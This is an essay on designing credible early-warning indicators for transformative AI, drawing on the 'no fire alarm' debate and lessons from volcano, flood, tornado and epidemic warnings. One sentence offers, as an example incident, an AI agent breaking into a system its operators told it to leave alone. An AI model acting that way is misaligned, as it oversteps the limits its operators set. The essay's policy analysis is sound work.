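# Designing credible early-warning indicators for transformative AI

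## What an early-warning indicator is and what it must achieve

An early-warning indicator for transformative AI is a measurement repeated at regular intervals and compared with a threshold chosen beforehand. Its purpose is to show that AI is about to change society on a very large scale while there is still time to prepare. Few such indicators exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of work on predicting advanced AI, lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field. Some leading companies track how far AI has taken over their own research, but this tracking is voluntary, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the coverage as incomplete and uneven.

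### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. He suggests that part of the reason may be talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), an economic research agenda, adds that the transition to transformative AI would take much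 less time than the earlier ones did, which may matter more than its size to anyone designing a warning.

The definition is hard to build warnings around. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky saw the difficulty and offered a more detailed version with three alternatives. First, AI could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that is later credited with such a transition. Second, AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Third, a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. A statistician could try to check only the condition on jobs and wages.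 All three are looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, because Karnofsky wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities but still transform the world through a few fields.

### Indicators, forecasts and incidents

Suppose a statistics office asks the leading AI companies every quarter what fraction of their research contributions AI systems produced, and has promised to issue a warning when the fraction passes 80 percent. The fraction is the indicator and 80 percent is the threshold. If the office issues a warning in January 2028 and the transition to transformative AI begins in January 2030, the lead time is two years. A warning is a false alarm if no transition follows, and a transition that begins without a warning is a miss.

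The office also needs to set the period within which it expects the event, a number that designers of warnings easily forget. Without it, nobody could call a warning false, since the office could always reply that the event has not happened yet.

People often confuse indicators with forecasts. A forecast is a statement about the future, typically a probability with a date. In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, though he admitted that he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about the timing. An indicator measures a present quantity. Choosing a threshold of 80 percent rather than 40 does rest on some belief about what comes afterwards, so every threshold involves a forecast of a sort. But once the office has set the threshold, someone who rejects that belief can still check the reading.

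An incident is an event in which something goes wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a system its operators had told it to leave alone. Incidents can prompt governments to act when statistics do not. But they happen at unpredictable times and have no threshold set in advance, so observers must argue afterwards about how much each one meant.

### The warning chain

A measurement protects people only if someone detects the signal, someone interprets it as a sign of the danger, someone with standing announces it, and the people able to respond act. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's definition of *early warning system* divides the work a little differently, into knowledge of the risk, monitoring, communication by an official source, and preparedness. It adds that a failure in one component can cause the whole system to fail.

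The imaginary statistics office could measure correctly and still fail to prompt action in three ways. Its figure might pass 80 percent, but the companies reply that most of the AI's contributions were trivial, so the signal fails at interpretation. The office's own analysts might accept the figure, but their director holds it back until after an election. Or the director might publish at once, but the ministers who read the warning have no plan and no legal power to act. If detection never fails and each of the three later steps works four times in five, independently of the others, a true signal leads to action with probability 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Better instruments could not raise that probability, because the calculation already assumes perfect detection.

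### The argument that there is no fire alarm

The best-known argument against hoping for a warning concerns the interpretation step. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI and never will be one.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room and then let white smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even when it grew thick enough to make them cough. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone,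 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³) would be expected to produce at least one report.

The general finding has held up. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 analysis of related experiments on helping, in which people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. It also describes later studies in which the presence of others sometimes made people more likely to help, depending on whether the bystanders shared a group identity, so the effect is less uniform than the smoke-filled room experiment suggests.

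Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something that may be harmless. Each person stays outwardly calm, sees that the others look calm too, and concludes that all is well. A fire alarm creates common knowledge that there may be a fire, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm sounds. On his account, they leave because the alarm makes them confident that they can do so without embarrassment.

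One reason to expect no equivalent for AGI is that leading researchers have failed to foresee advances they were about to make themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before the two of them flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first. If the people at the front of a field cannot see an advance coming, outsiders have little chance, because the date depends on what the best-informed project knows and outsiders have only average knowledge. Researchers also cannot judge how close an advance is by how hard their work feels. It always feels hard, because their employers pay them to do what no one can yet do easily.

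The other part is that people can dispute what a sign means. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than many had supposed. A sceptic can say of any later feat that it, too, needed less than people thought. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that the signs will remain open to dispute until an AGI is running, and that anyone who waits for a clear sign before preparing will never prepare. He added that nobody had described a concrete alarm, including how much time it would leave and what work should wait until it sounded, and he predicted that if someone did, the next person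 to propose one would name something completely different.

Researchers have since become more willing to name signs. In twenty-two interview transcripts for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants discuss milestones or evidence that would considerably change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, demonstrations of autonomous research five times, and gains in researchers' productivity three times, with one participant naming a tenfold gain. But the answers vary widely, much as Yudkowsky predicted, and some are barely measurable, such as the point at which people cannot understand how a model works at all, which was one participant's milestone.

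His prediction that the dispute would continue has also held up. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes the result as the revival of a long-running debate. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recounts the same warnings but says he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Still, the resignation and the estimate are personal testimony, and neither was tied to an agreed threshold, so we can learn little from them about how a designed indicator would fare.

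### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment slows people down but doubts that alarms remove that fear. Her first objection is that people often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was sounding. This is a single unpublished demonstration, and the rest of her evidence on this point is mostly anecdotal. Proulx (1994) tested the question better in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, by filming drills in four apartment buildings where the written procedure was for everyone to leave or move to a place of refuge. Residents started evacuating from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes after the alarm began, although most of those who heard it started within about two and a half minutes. They also knew that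 a drill was due that week. So alarms do get people to move, but less reliably than Yudkowsky's account requires.

Grace's second objection is that societies have grown cautious about other dangers without any decisive moment. Concern over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms, began with a few scientists and grew until the Asilomar conference, despite opposition that lasted to the end. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the theory that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and national bans followed, but smaller groups had already raised the concern and investigated it. Concern over climate change also spread without a single decisive event. In Grace's picture, one person mentions a smell, another agrees, a third goes to look, and alarm rises or subsides through such exchanges. She offers these histories as impressions rather than close study.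 This kind of escalation can also take years, and Grace concedes in a note that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late.

Grace's third point, that people build fire alarms, is the most useful for designing an indicator. Someone decided how much smoke should set off the bell, and a dean wrote the rule that students must leave the dormitory when it rings. The dean was nowhere near the smoke and risked no embarrassment by being careful. Proulx and Richardson's *Evacuation* likewise recommends that the design team and the building's managers write a fire safety plan with the fire department before anyone moves in, and that every tenant get a copy. For AI, Grace similarly recommends finding benchmarks whose meaning depends little on personal judgment, choosing them before the social pressures begin, measuring them carefully, and getting authoritative bodies to accept in advance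 both their importance and the precautions that should follow.

This answers more of Yudkowsky's argument than it may seem to. He shows that no sign will prove to everyone that AGI is near. But a fire alarm can work without proving that there is a fire, because people have agreed beforehand what to do when it rings. Agreeing on a response is less demanding than agreeing on a probability. Yudkowsky can reply that a society able to make such an agreement sensibly would already be acting on the evidence it has. The whole case for building indicators depends on whether people find it easier to commit to caution in advance than to exercise it when the time comes, which is an empirical question.

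### Doubt and dismissal

Motivated dismissal means rejecting a warning because one doesn't want it to be true, by standards one would not apply to welcome news. A reasonable doubter applies the same standards to welcome and unwelcome readings, and can say what further evidence would settle the question. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) notes that executives are growing very rich while they warn of an apocalypse. That is a fair reason to want measurements from somebody else, and it would become motivated dismissal only if someone went on to reject those measurements too. People can find it hard to tell which of the two they are doing. Students who had sat through the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour, or even a gas meant to make them answer truthfully, and nearly all denied that the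 other people in the room had influenced them.

### Four demands

An indicator that is to survive the whole chain has to be valid, early, hard to game and hard to explain away.

An early-warning indicator is valid if its readings rise because transformative AI is getting closer and seldom for any other reason, a test that victory at chess failed.

An indicator is early if its lead time is longer than the response takes. If a law takes eighteen months to pass, a warning six months ahead helps only those who already have a draft ready. Karnofsky's condition on jobs and wages is useful as a definition of transformative AI but would make a poor indicator, because by the time AI could do the work behind half the world's wages, transformative AI would already have arrived.

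Companies that build AI could game the indicators because they hold most of the data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* considers them best placed to measure early signs of automated research, such as the share of code changes that AI agents write. But they also have reasons to understate these signs to avoid regulation, or overstate them to impress investors. A firm could raise the share of AI-written changes by having its agents split their work into smaller pieces. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore asks policymakers to consider requiring standardized reports to governments and outside auditors.

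An indicator is hard to explain away if the people most likely to reject a warning accepted the measure, the threshold and what crossing it would mean before anyone knew the result. They can still change their minds, but they should then explain what has changed. It is difficult to make an indicator both early and hard to explain away, because the earliest signs are the easiest to dispute. A running AGI would be nearly impossible to explain away, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

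## What volcano, storm and earthquake warnings teach

Volcanologists know how hard it is to warn early and still convince people. In *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues describe the warnings they gave at Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991. They conclude that scientists at a long-quiet volcano will lack credibility until it erupts, when it is too late. Their own warnings worked, but only narrowly. In Colombia, Italy and Spain, officials hesitated, reassured people or waited, and many died.

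### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. During its 1845 eruption, a mudflow killed about 1,000 people in the valley where the town of Armero later stood. Earthquakes began in November 1984, and activity increased steadily until September 1985, according to Scientific American's *November 13, 1985*. The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) records that scientists did not install seismographs until the late spring and summer of 1985. In October they produced a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of future mudflows.

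The officials who received the map did not order an evacuation. Voight (1990) reconstructed their decisions over the preceding year in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* and found that the government was unwilling to accept the economic losses and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm. The scientists had identified the danger correctly, but officials were waiting for a more precise forecast of its timing than the scientists could give. The volcano erupted two days before a planned review of Armero's emergency plan.

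On 13 November ash began to fall on Armero. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* quotes a resident who went to church for advice, where the priest told her to enjoy the beautiful show. That night a fairly small eruption melted about a tenth of the volcano's ice and sent mudflows down the valleys at 30 kilometres an hour. They took more than two hours to reach Armero, and about 23,000 people died. There was still time to act after the eruption started, but nobody had prepared the town to use it.

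### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years, and many people who lived near it did not know it was a volcano. In August 1990 a nun, Sister Emma Fondevilla, told the Philippine volcanology institute that the Aeta, the indigenous people of the mountain, had reported rumbling and cracked ground. The institute sent a team, which concluded that volcanic activity was not the cause. On 2 April 1991 explosions opened new steam vents, and she returned to the institute the next day. The institute set up a portable seismograph, which recorded about 500 earthquakes. The institute still could not tell whether magma was involved, but it recommended that everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit leave, and about 5,000 Aeta moved to camps.

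American volcanologists joined the institute later that month. The team thought the unrest could be caused by ordinary fault movement, hot groundwater or rising magma. They could not tell which from earthquakes alone, because similar swarms had continued for years at other volcanoes without an eruption. So they measured sulphur dioxide from a helicopter and found that about 500 tonnes a day were escaping. Within two weeks the rate rose tenfold, which they took to mean that magma was rising. A colleague overseas, who had only the early earthquake data, faxed them to say that he thought the swarm was not very dangerous. They set his opinion aside because they had the gas readings. They later learned that something else could have caused the rise in gas, so it was weaker evidence than they had thought.

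On 13 May they introduced a scale of five alert levels rather than promising to predict the eruption. They revised the scale after the crisis.

| Level | Meaning in May 1991 | Meaning from December 1992 | Date reached in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrest, but no eruption imminent | Unchanged | – |
| 2 | Magma probably involved; could eventually lead to an eruption | Unchanged | 13 May |
| 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues | Eruption possible, probably within days to weeks | 5 June |
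| 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | Large explosive eruption likely, possible within hours to days | 7 June |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Large explosive eruption in progress | 9 June |

The levels were meant to describe the volcano's present state, but the public took them as predictions. Many people thought that "possible within 2 weeks" meant an eruption on the fourteenth day. When 24 hours passed at Level 4 without an explosion, journalists complained that the scientists had been wrong. Officials understood that each level was more serious than the one below, which was enough for them to build evacuation plans around the scale. Only the institute's director could set the level. The rules also required a week's wait before lowering the alert from 4 to 3, because volcanoes often go quiet shortly before they erupt.

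The scientists still had to persuade people to take the scale seriously. Residents and officials suspected them of being incompetent, seeking publicity, raising money for their agencies and working for the US military. Newhall later listed other obstacles, including a communist insurgency and negotiations over American bases. The team's best means of persuasion was a film by the volcanologist Maurice Krafft, made in response to the disaster at Ruiz, with footage of hot ash flows and mudflows. They showed it to everyone from President Corazon Aquino to villagers, and handed out about fifty copies. Most viewers were shocked and disbelieving at first, but the film slowly persuaded some sceptics. The team allowed only a short segment on television because they feared exaggerating the danger, a decision they later regretted.

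On 9 June observers mistook a low cloud of ash for a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and rock, and the institute raised the alert to Level 5. Punongbayan and colleagues think this mistake helped persuade more people to leave. The next day 14,500 Americans left Clark Air Base, and the mayor of the neighbouring city accused them of overreacting. Large explosions began on 12 June, and the main eruption followed on 15 June. By then more than 60,000 people had fled. The scientists estimate that over 20,000 of them would certainly have died if they had stayed. Between 200 and 300 people did die, about 180 of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. The team had treated this danger as little more than a nuisance.

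The team is describing its own success, but it is frank about its errors and how close the timing was. They became confident that an eruption was imminent only six days before the large explosions. They also describe losing some of the trust they had earned. In July 1992 the institute declared Level 5 again because lava was slowly piling up inside the crater, which technically counted as an eruption, and it kept the alert at that level for months while residents could see nothing happening.

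### L'Aquila, 2009

By early 2009, months of small tremors had unsettled the Italian city of L'Aquila, and an amateur was telling residents he had evidence of a coming earthquake. Geologists rejected his method. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, a commission of experts met on 31 March to assess the evidence and advise the government. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told the public that the tremors were no cause for alarm. On 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

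Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths. According to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, the prosecutors argued that his reassurances had led people to sleep indoors that night. In 2012 a judge sentenced all seven to six years in prison. In his reasoning, which Physics World quotes, he accused them of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" that the department's head had ordered. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court upheld both outcomes in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

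The charges concerned a poor assessment of the risk and false reassurance, although people often describe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. No seismologist could have given the date, and most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake. Officials could honestly have said that a large one was unlikely but possible, and that people in weak buildings should take care. Instead, they tried to quiet an alarmist by telling people they were safe. A minister could give the same false reassurance about AI by treating an indicator reading below the threshold as proof that nothing is coming.

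### Valencia, 2024

Spain's weather agency gave two days' notice of the storm that struck the Valencia region on Tuesday, 29 October 2024. ABC News' *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them* reports that on Sunday the agency put the chance of torrential rain at 70 percent, and that it issued its highest alert at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning. At 1 p.m. that day, Carlos Mazón, the regional president, announced that the storm would weaken by 6 p.m.

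People were calling the emergency number for help by 5:10 p.m., according to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025). An official later testified that he had twice proposed an alert to mobile phones before 6 p.m. and had drafted one by 5:45. His draft told people to move to a higher floor. The regional government sent its first alert at 8:11 p.m., but Ara reports that this advice appeared only in the second message.

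Most of the victims were already dead. The investigating judge's first report, summarized in Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain/Floods*, found that most had disappeared between 7 and 8 p.m., many of them in garages, basements and lifts. If the government had sent the draft when it was ready, residents would have had more than an hour to get upstairs. The report put the death toll at 224, while *Dos años de la DANA* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) puts it at 233.

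In October 2026 the judge found clear signs that two officials, the former regional interior minister Salomé Pradas and the former emergencies chief Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths in one district. She also found that they had not understood their powers, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). Mazón's party says his absence from the emergency meeting made no difference because he was in contact with Pradas by phone. The investigation continues, so no court has yet decided who was responsible for the delay.

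### What false alarms cost

Officials often hesitate to issue warnings because they fear, as the scientists at Pinatubo did, that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

The strongest evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings comes from casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The study had no data on how people responded to warnings, so the behavioural explanation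 is an inference.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone, usually within weeks of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. About 65 percent thought false alarms were rare, rating their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed the ratio to be. However, the researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18 percent lower odds of residents taking any protective action.

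It is hard to see how a false-alarm ratio could change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs about the ratio. People may have learned from past false alarms without being able to estimate how frequent they were, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution, and only 11 percent of the households in their sample took part.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto) found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. But about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left fewer places with reliable warnings for comparison.

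An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from that of other local differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide on a series of imaginary winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. Each participant saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Those whose advice included more false alarms followed it less often and made worse decisions. A small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference, but stating the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions. Among the 354 participants, the cry-wolf effect was statistically significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

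I would not expect that advice about probabilities to work everywhere.

The players had many nights to learn what a 30 percent chance meant in practice, while the officials at Pinatubo faced a single decision. Most of the officials could not easily use a probability, so they asked the scientists for a best guess.

Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but not enough to justify holding back a well-founded warning. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead times affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing many more or many fewer warnings. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, because compliance falls most when people interpret them as predictions that keep failing.

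### How people decide to act

The disaster researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry developed the Protective Action Decision Model to explain what happens between hearing a warning and acting on it. People notice signs in their surroundings, the behaviour of others, and official messages. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, and whether they must do it now. Their answers depend on how they see the danger, how well they think each precaution would work, how much money or effort it would take, and how far they trust the people giving advice. Anyone unsure of an answer looks for more information, usually by calling relatives, asking neighbours or checking another channel. People who decide to leave may still be unable to, for example because they have no car.

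In this model, checking with others is a normal step rather than a sign of apathy, and it uses up lead time. People spend less time checking when several trusted sources agree and tell them exactly what to do. The woman in Armero checked with a man she trusted, who gave her the wrong answer. In Valencia, the first alert lacked the most important instruction. At Pinatubo, the scientists moved their own camp from 7 to 22 kilometres from the summit, partly as an example to others. They also came to think that a mayor who had lived through an eruption would persuade other mayors better than a scientist could. Trainor and colleagues found that households with an emergency plan were more likely to act. The model explains why people delay better than it predicts how many will.

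### What carries over to AI

The most useful precedent for AI is the alert scale at Pinatubo. The scientists did not know whether or when the volcano would erupt, but they could describe its present state in levels, and officials could prepare a response for each one. An AI scale could work the same way, with one body setting the level and a rule for lowering it. The wording would need testing on people outside the field, since the public misunderstood even a careful phrase such as "possible within 2 weeks". Each level would need an instruction as concrete as "go upstairs", addressed to the ministers, regulators or companies expected to follow it.

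The evidence on false alarms applies less well to AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family a few minutes, and everyone soon learns whether it came, whereas pausing an AI project could cost a company billions, and an alert might stay in force for years without a visible event. The long Level 5 alert of 1992 is probably a better guide to that situation than the tornado studies.

A warning about AI can also change the danger itself. A volcano warning does not affect how fast magma rises, but an AI company might respond to a warning by slowing down, speeding up to beat its rivals, or changing what it reports. If it slowed down and no transition followed, observers would struggle to tell a false alarm from a warning that had worked.

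The largest difference is that transformative AI has never happened, so nobody can check its indicators against past cases. Tornado forecasters can count their false alarms and misses and adjust, because about 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year. Pinatubo is the closest comparison, because the team had no earlier measurements of the volcano and no record of what had preceded its past eruptions. But they could date its old deposits, which suggested a large eruption every 500 to 1,000 years, and they knew how other volcanoes had behaved. Designers of AI indicators have only looser comparisons, such as earlier technologies and earlier jumps in AI capability, so they will have to set their first thresholds largely by judgment.

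## What epidemic warnings teach

In an epidemic, the people who know most about the danger are often the ones a warning would hurt. A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists, much as an AI company that reports an alarming reading may prompt regulation of its own work. The World Health Organization (WHO) can officially declare an international emergency under the International Health Regulations, which 197 states have joined. Critics have accused the WHO of declaring emergencies both too readily and too late.

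### How WHO declares an emergency

Under the regulations, national officials ask four questions about an outbreak. Is its impact on public health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

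WHO's Director-General then consults the affected country and normally convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, who advise on whether to declare an emergency. An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, endangers other states through the spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General makes the final decision. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's fifteen members had opposed it. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines the recommendations that follow a declaration as non-binding advice, so a declaration obliges governments to do very little.

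Governments have good reasons to hide an outbreak or play it down. In 2003 China concealed the extent of SARS for months. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days, many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. Governments that watched this learned that reporting an outbreak openly can harm their own country. WHO may also use unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, which makes concealment harder but does not reward honesty.

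### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march. Tests found a swine flu virus that experts believed was the type that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry commissioned by the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine but the disease never reappeared. Officials stopped the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

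The government was right to take the virus seriously. The experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, and even 2 percent was enough to justify making a vaccine. It is much harder to see why those odds justified committing to vaccinate the whole population when no second outbreak had appeared. One adviser, the epidemiologist Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus had clearly spread. He was a mild man who did not press the point, and some colleagues later only vaguely remembered him mentioning stockpiling. The argument against waiting was that flu might spread faster than people could be vaccinated.

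Alexander also asked what new information would change the group's mind, and nobody answered him. By the time vaccination began in October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without a swine flu epidemic, but the programme had no set date on which anyone had to consider that fact. Ford's personal announcement must have made a reversal harder, and *Reflections*, the inquiry's closing chapter, treats it as too obvious to need arguing that he should not have taken the public lead.

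### H1N1, 2009

WHO declared its first international emergency in April 2009, over a new H1N1 flu virus, and on 11 June it declared a pandemic by moving to phase 6, the top of its alert scale. The phases tracked how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Several European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine once WHO reached phase 6, so a judgment about geographic spread triggered very large purchases. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated roughly six million people.

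Criticism of the H1N1 response came quickly. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) reported to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that the response had distorted public health priorities. Flynn also told the Assembly's health committee that this was "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech. In its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Assembly complained of wasted public money, unjustified fears and grave shortcomings in transparency. The resolution passed with 60 of 62 votes, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

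One charge was that drug companies had influenced the decision. The BMJ reported in June 2010 that experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for firms that stood to gain from it, and that WHO had not disclosed this. WHO had also kept the names of most Emergency Committee members secret to shield them from pressure.

Critics also accused WHO of changing the meaning of "pandemic" to fit the virus. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who wrote that WHO had dropped the requirements that the virus be completely novel and cause widespread, severe disease. They blamed rigid planning and rejected the idea of an industry conspiracy. In early May 2009 WHO did remove from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Peter Doshi, who examined the change for WHO's own *Bulletin* in 2011,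 argued that WHO could not have changed its formal definition because it had never had one.

A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the swine flu inquiry, reported on the affair to WHO's member states in 2011. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance, and noted that no critic had produced direct evidence that commercial interests had swayed WHO's decisions. It held that the official definition of a pandemic had always been based on spread, and that WHO's website had contradicted that definition. But it also criticised WHO for editing the page without notice or explanation, handling conflicts of interest poorly, and having no consistent measure of severity. The finding of no malfeasance seems right on the evidence, but it came too late to help WHO much, because secrecy had already made an honest decision look corrupt.

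The argument that the response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was an overreaction is weaker than it looked in 2010. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a 2012 study estimated around 280,000. That is comparable to an ordinary flu season, although the victims were much younger.

### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19

WHO learned in March 2014 that Ebola had broken out in Guinea. By June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. WHO officials worried that month that declaring an emergency might anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca, according to internal messages that the Associated Press obtained in 2015. The criticism over H1N1 may also have made them more cautious. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually caused more than 28,600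 cases and 11,300 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026).

With COVID-19, most of the delay came after the warning. WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again. By then WHO knew of 98 cases outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry that WHO's member states had requested, concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it a week earlier. The panel criticized governments more harshly, calling February 2020 a lost month because most of them waited to see what would happen.

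Many governments acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. Unlike the emergency declaration, that word had no legal force under the regulations, yet it had more effect. One explanation is that "public health emergency of international concern" means nothing to most people. Another is that hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing by then, and politicians were responding to those scenes. Both are probably true, but nobody can separate their effects because Tedros used the word while the hospitals were overflowing.

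### A higher tier, and its first test

WHO's member states have since added a higher level of alarm. Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 let the Director-General declare a "pandemic emergency" when a communicable disease meets all four of these conditions: it has spread widely across several countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid, coordinated international action. A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three, so the Director-General can declare the emergency before the damage occurs.

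Before the new tier took effect, Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) argued that the changes widen the definition of an emergency and enlarge the Director-General's powers. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Italy, rejected the amendments. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first, while the American, Italian, Argentine and Israeli objections seem to be political. If WHO ever declares a pandemic emergency, it will be using a level of alert that these countries have not accepted.

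The states also rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that fall short of an emergency. For early warning, this alert would have been more useful than the level they added at the top of the scale, where the danger is already plain.

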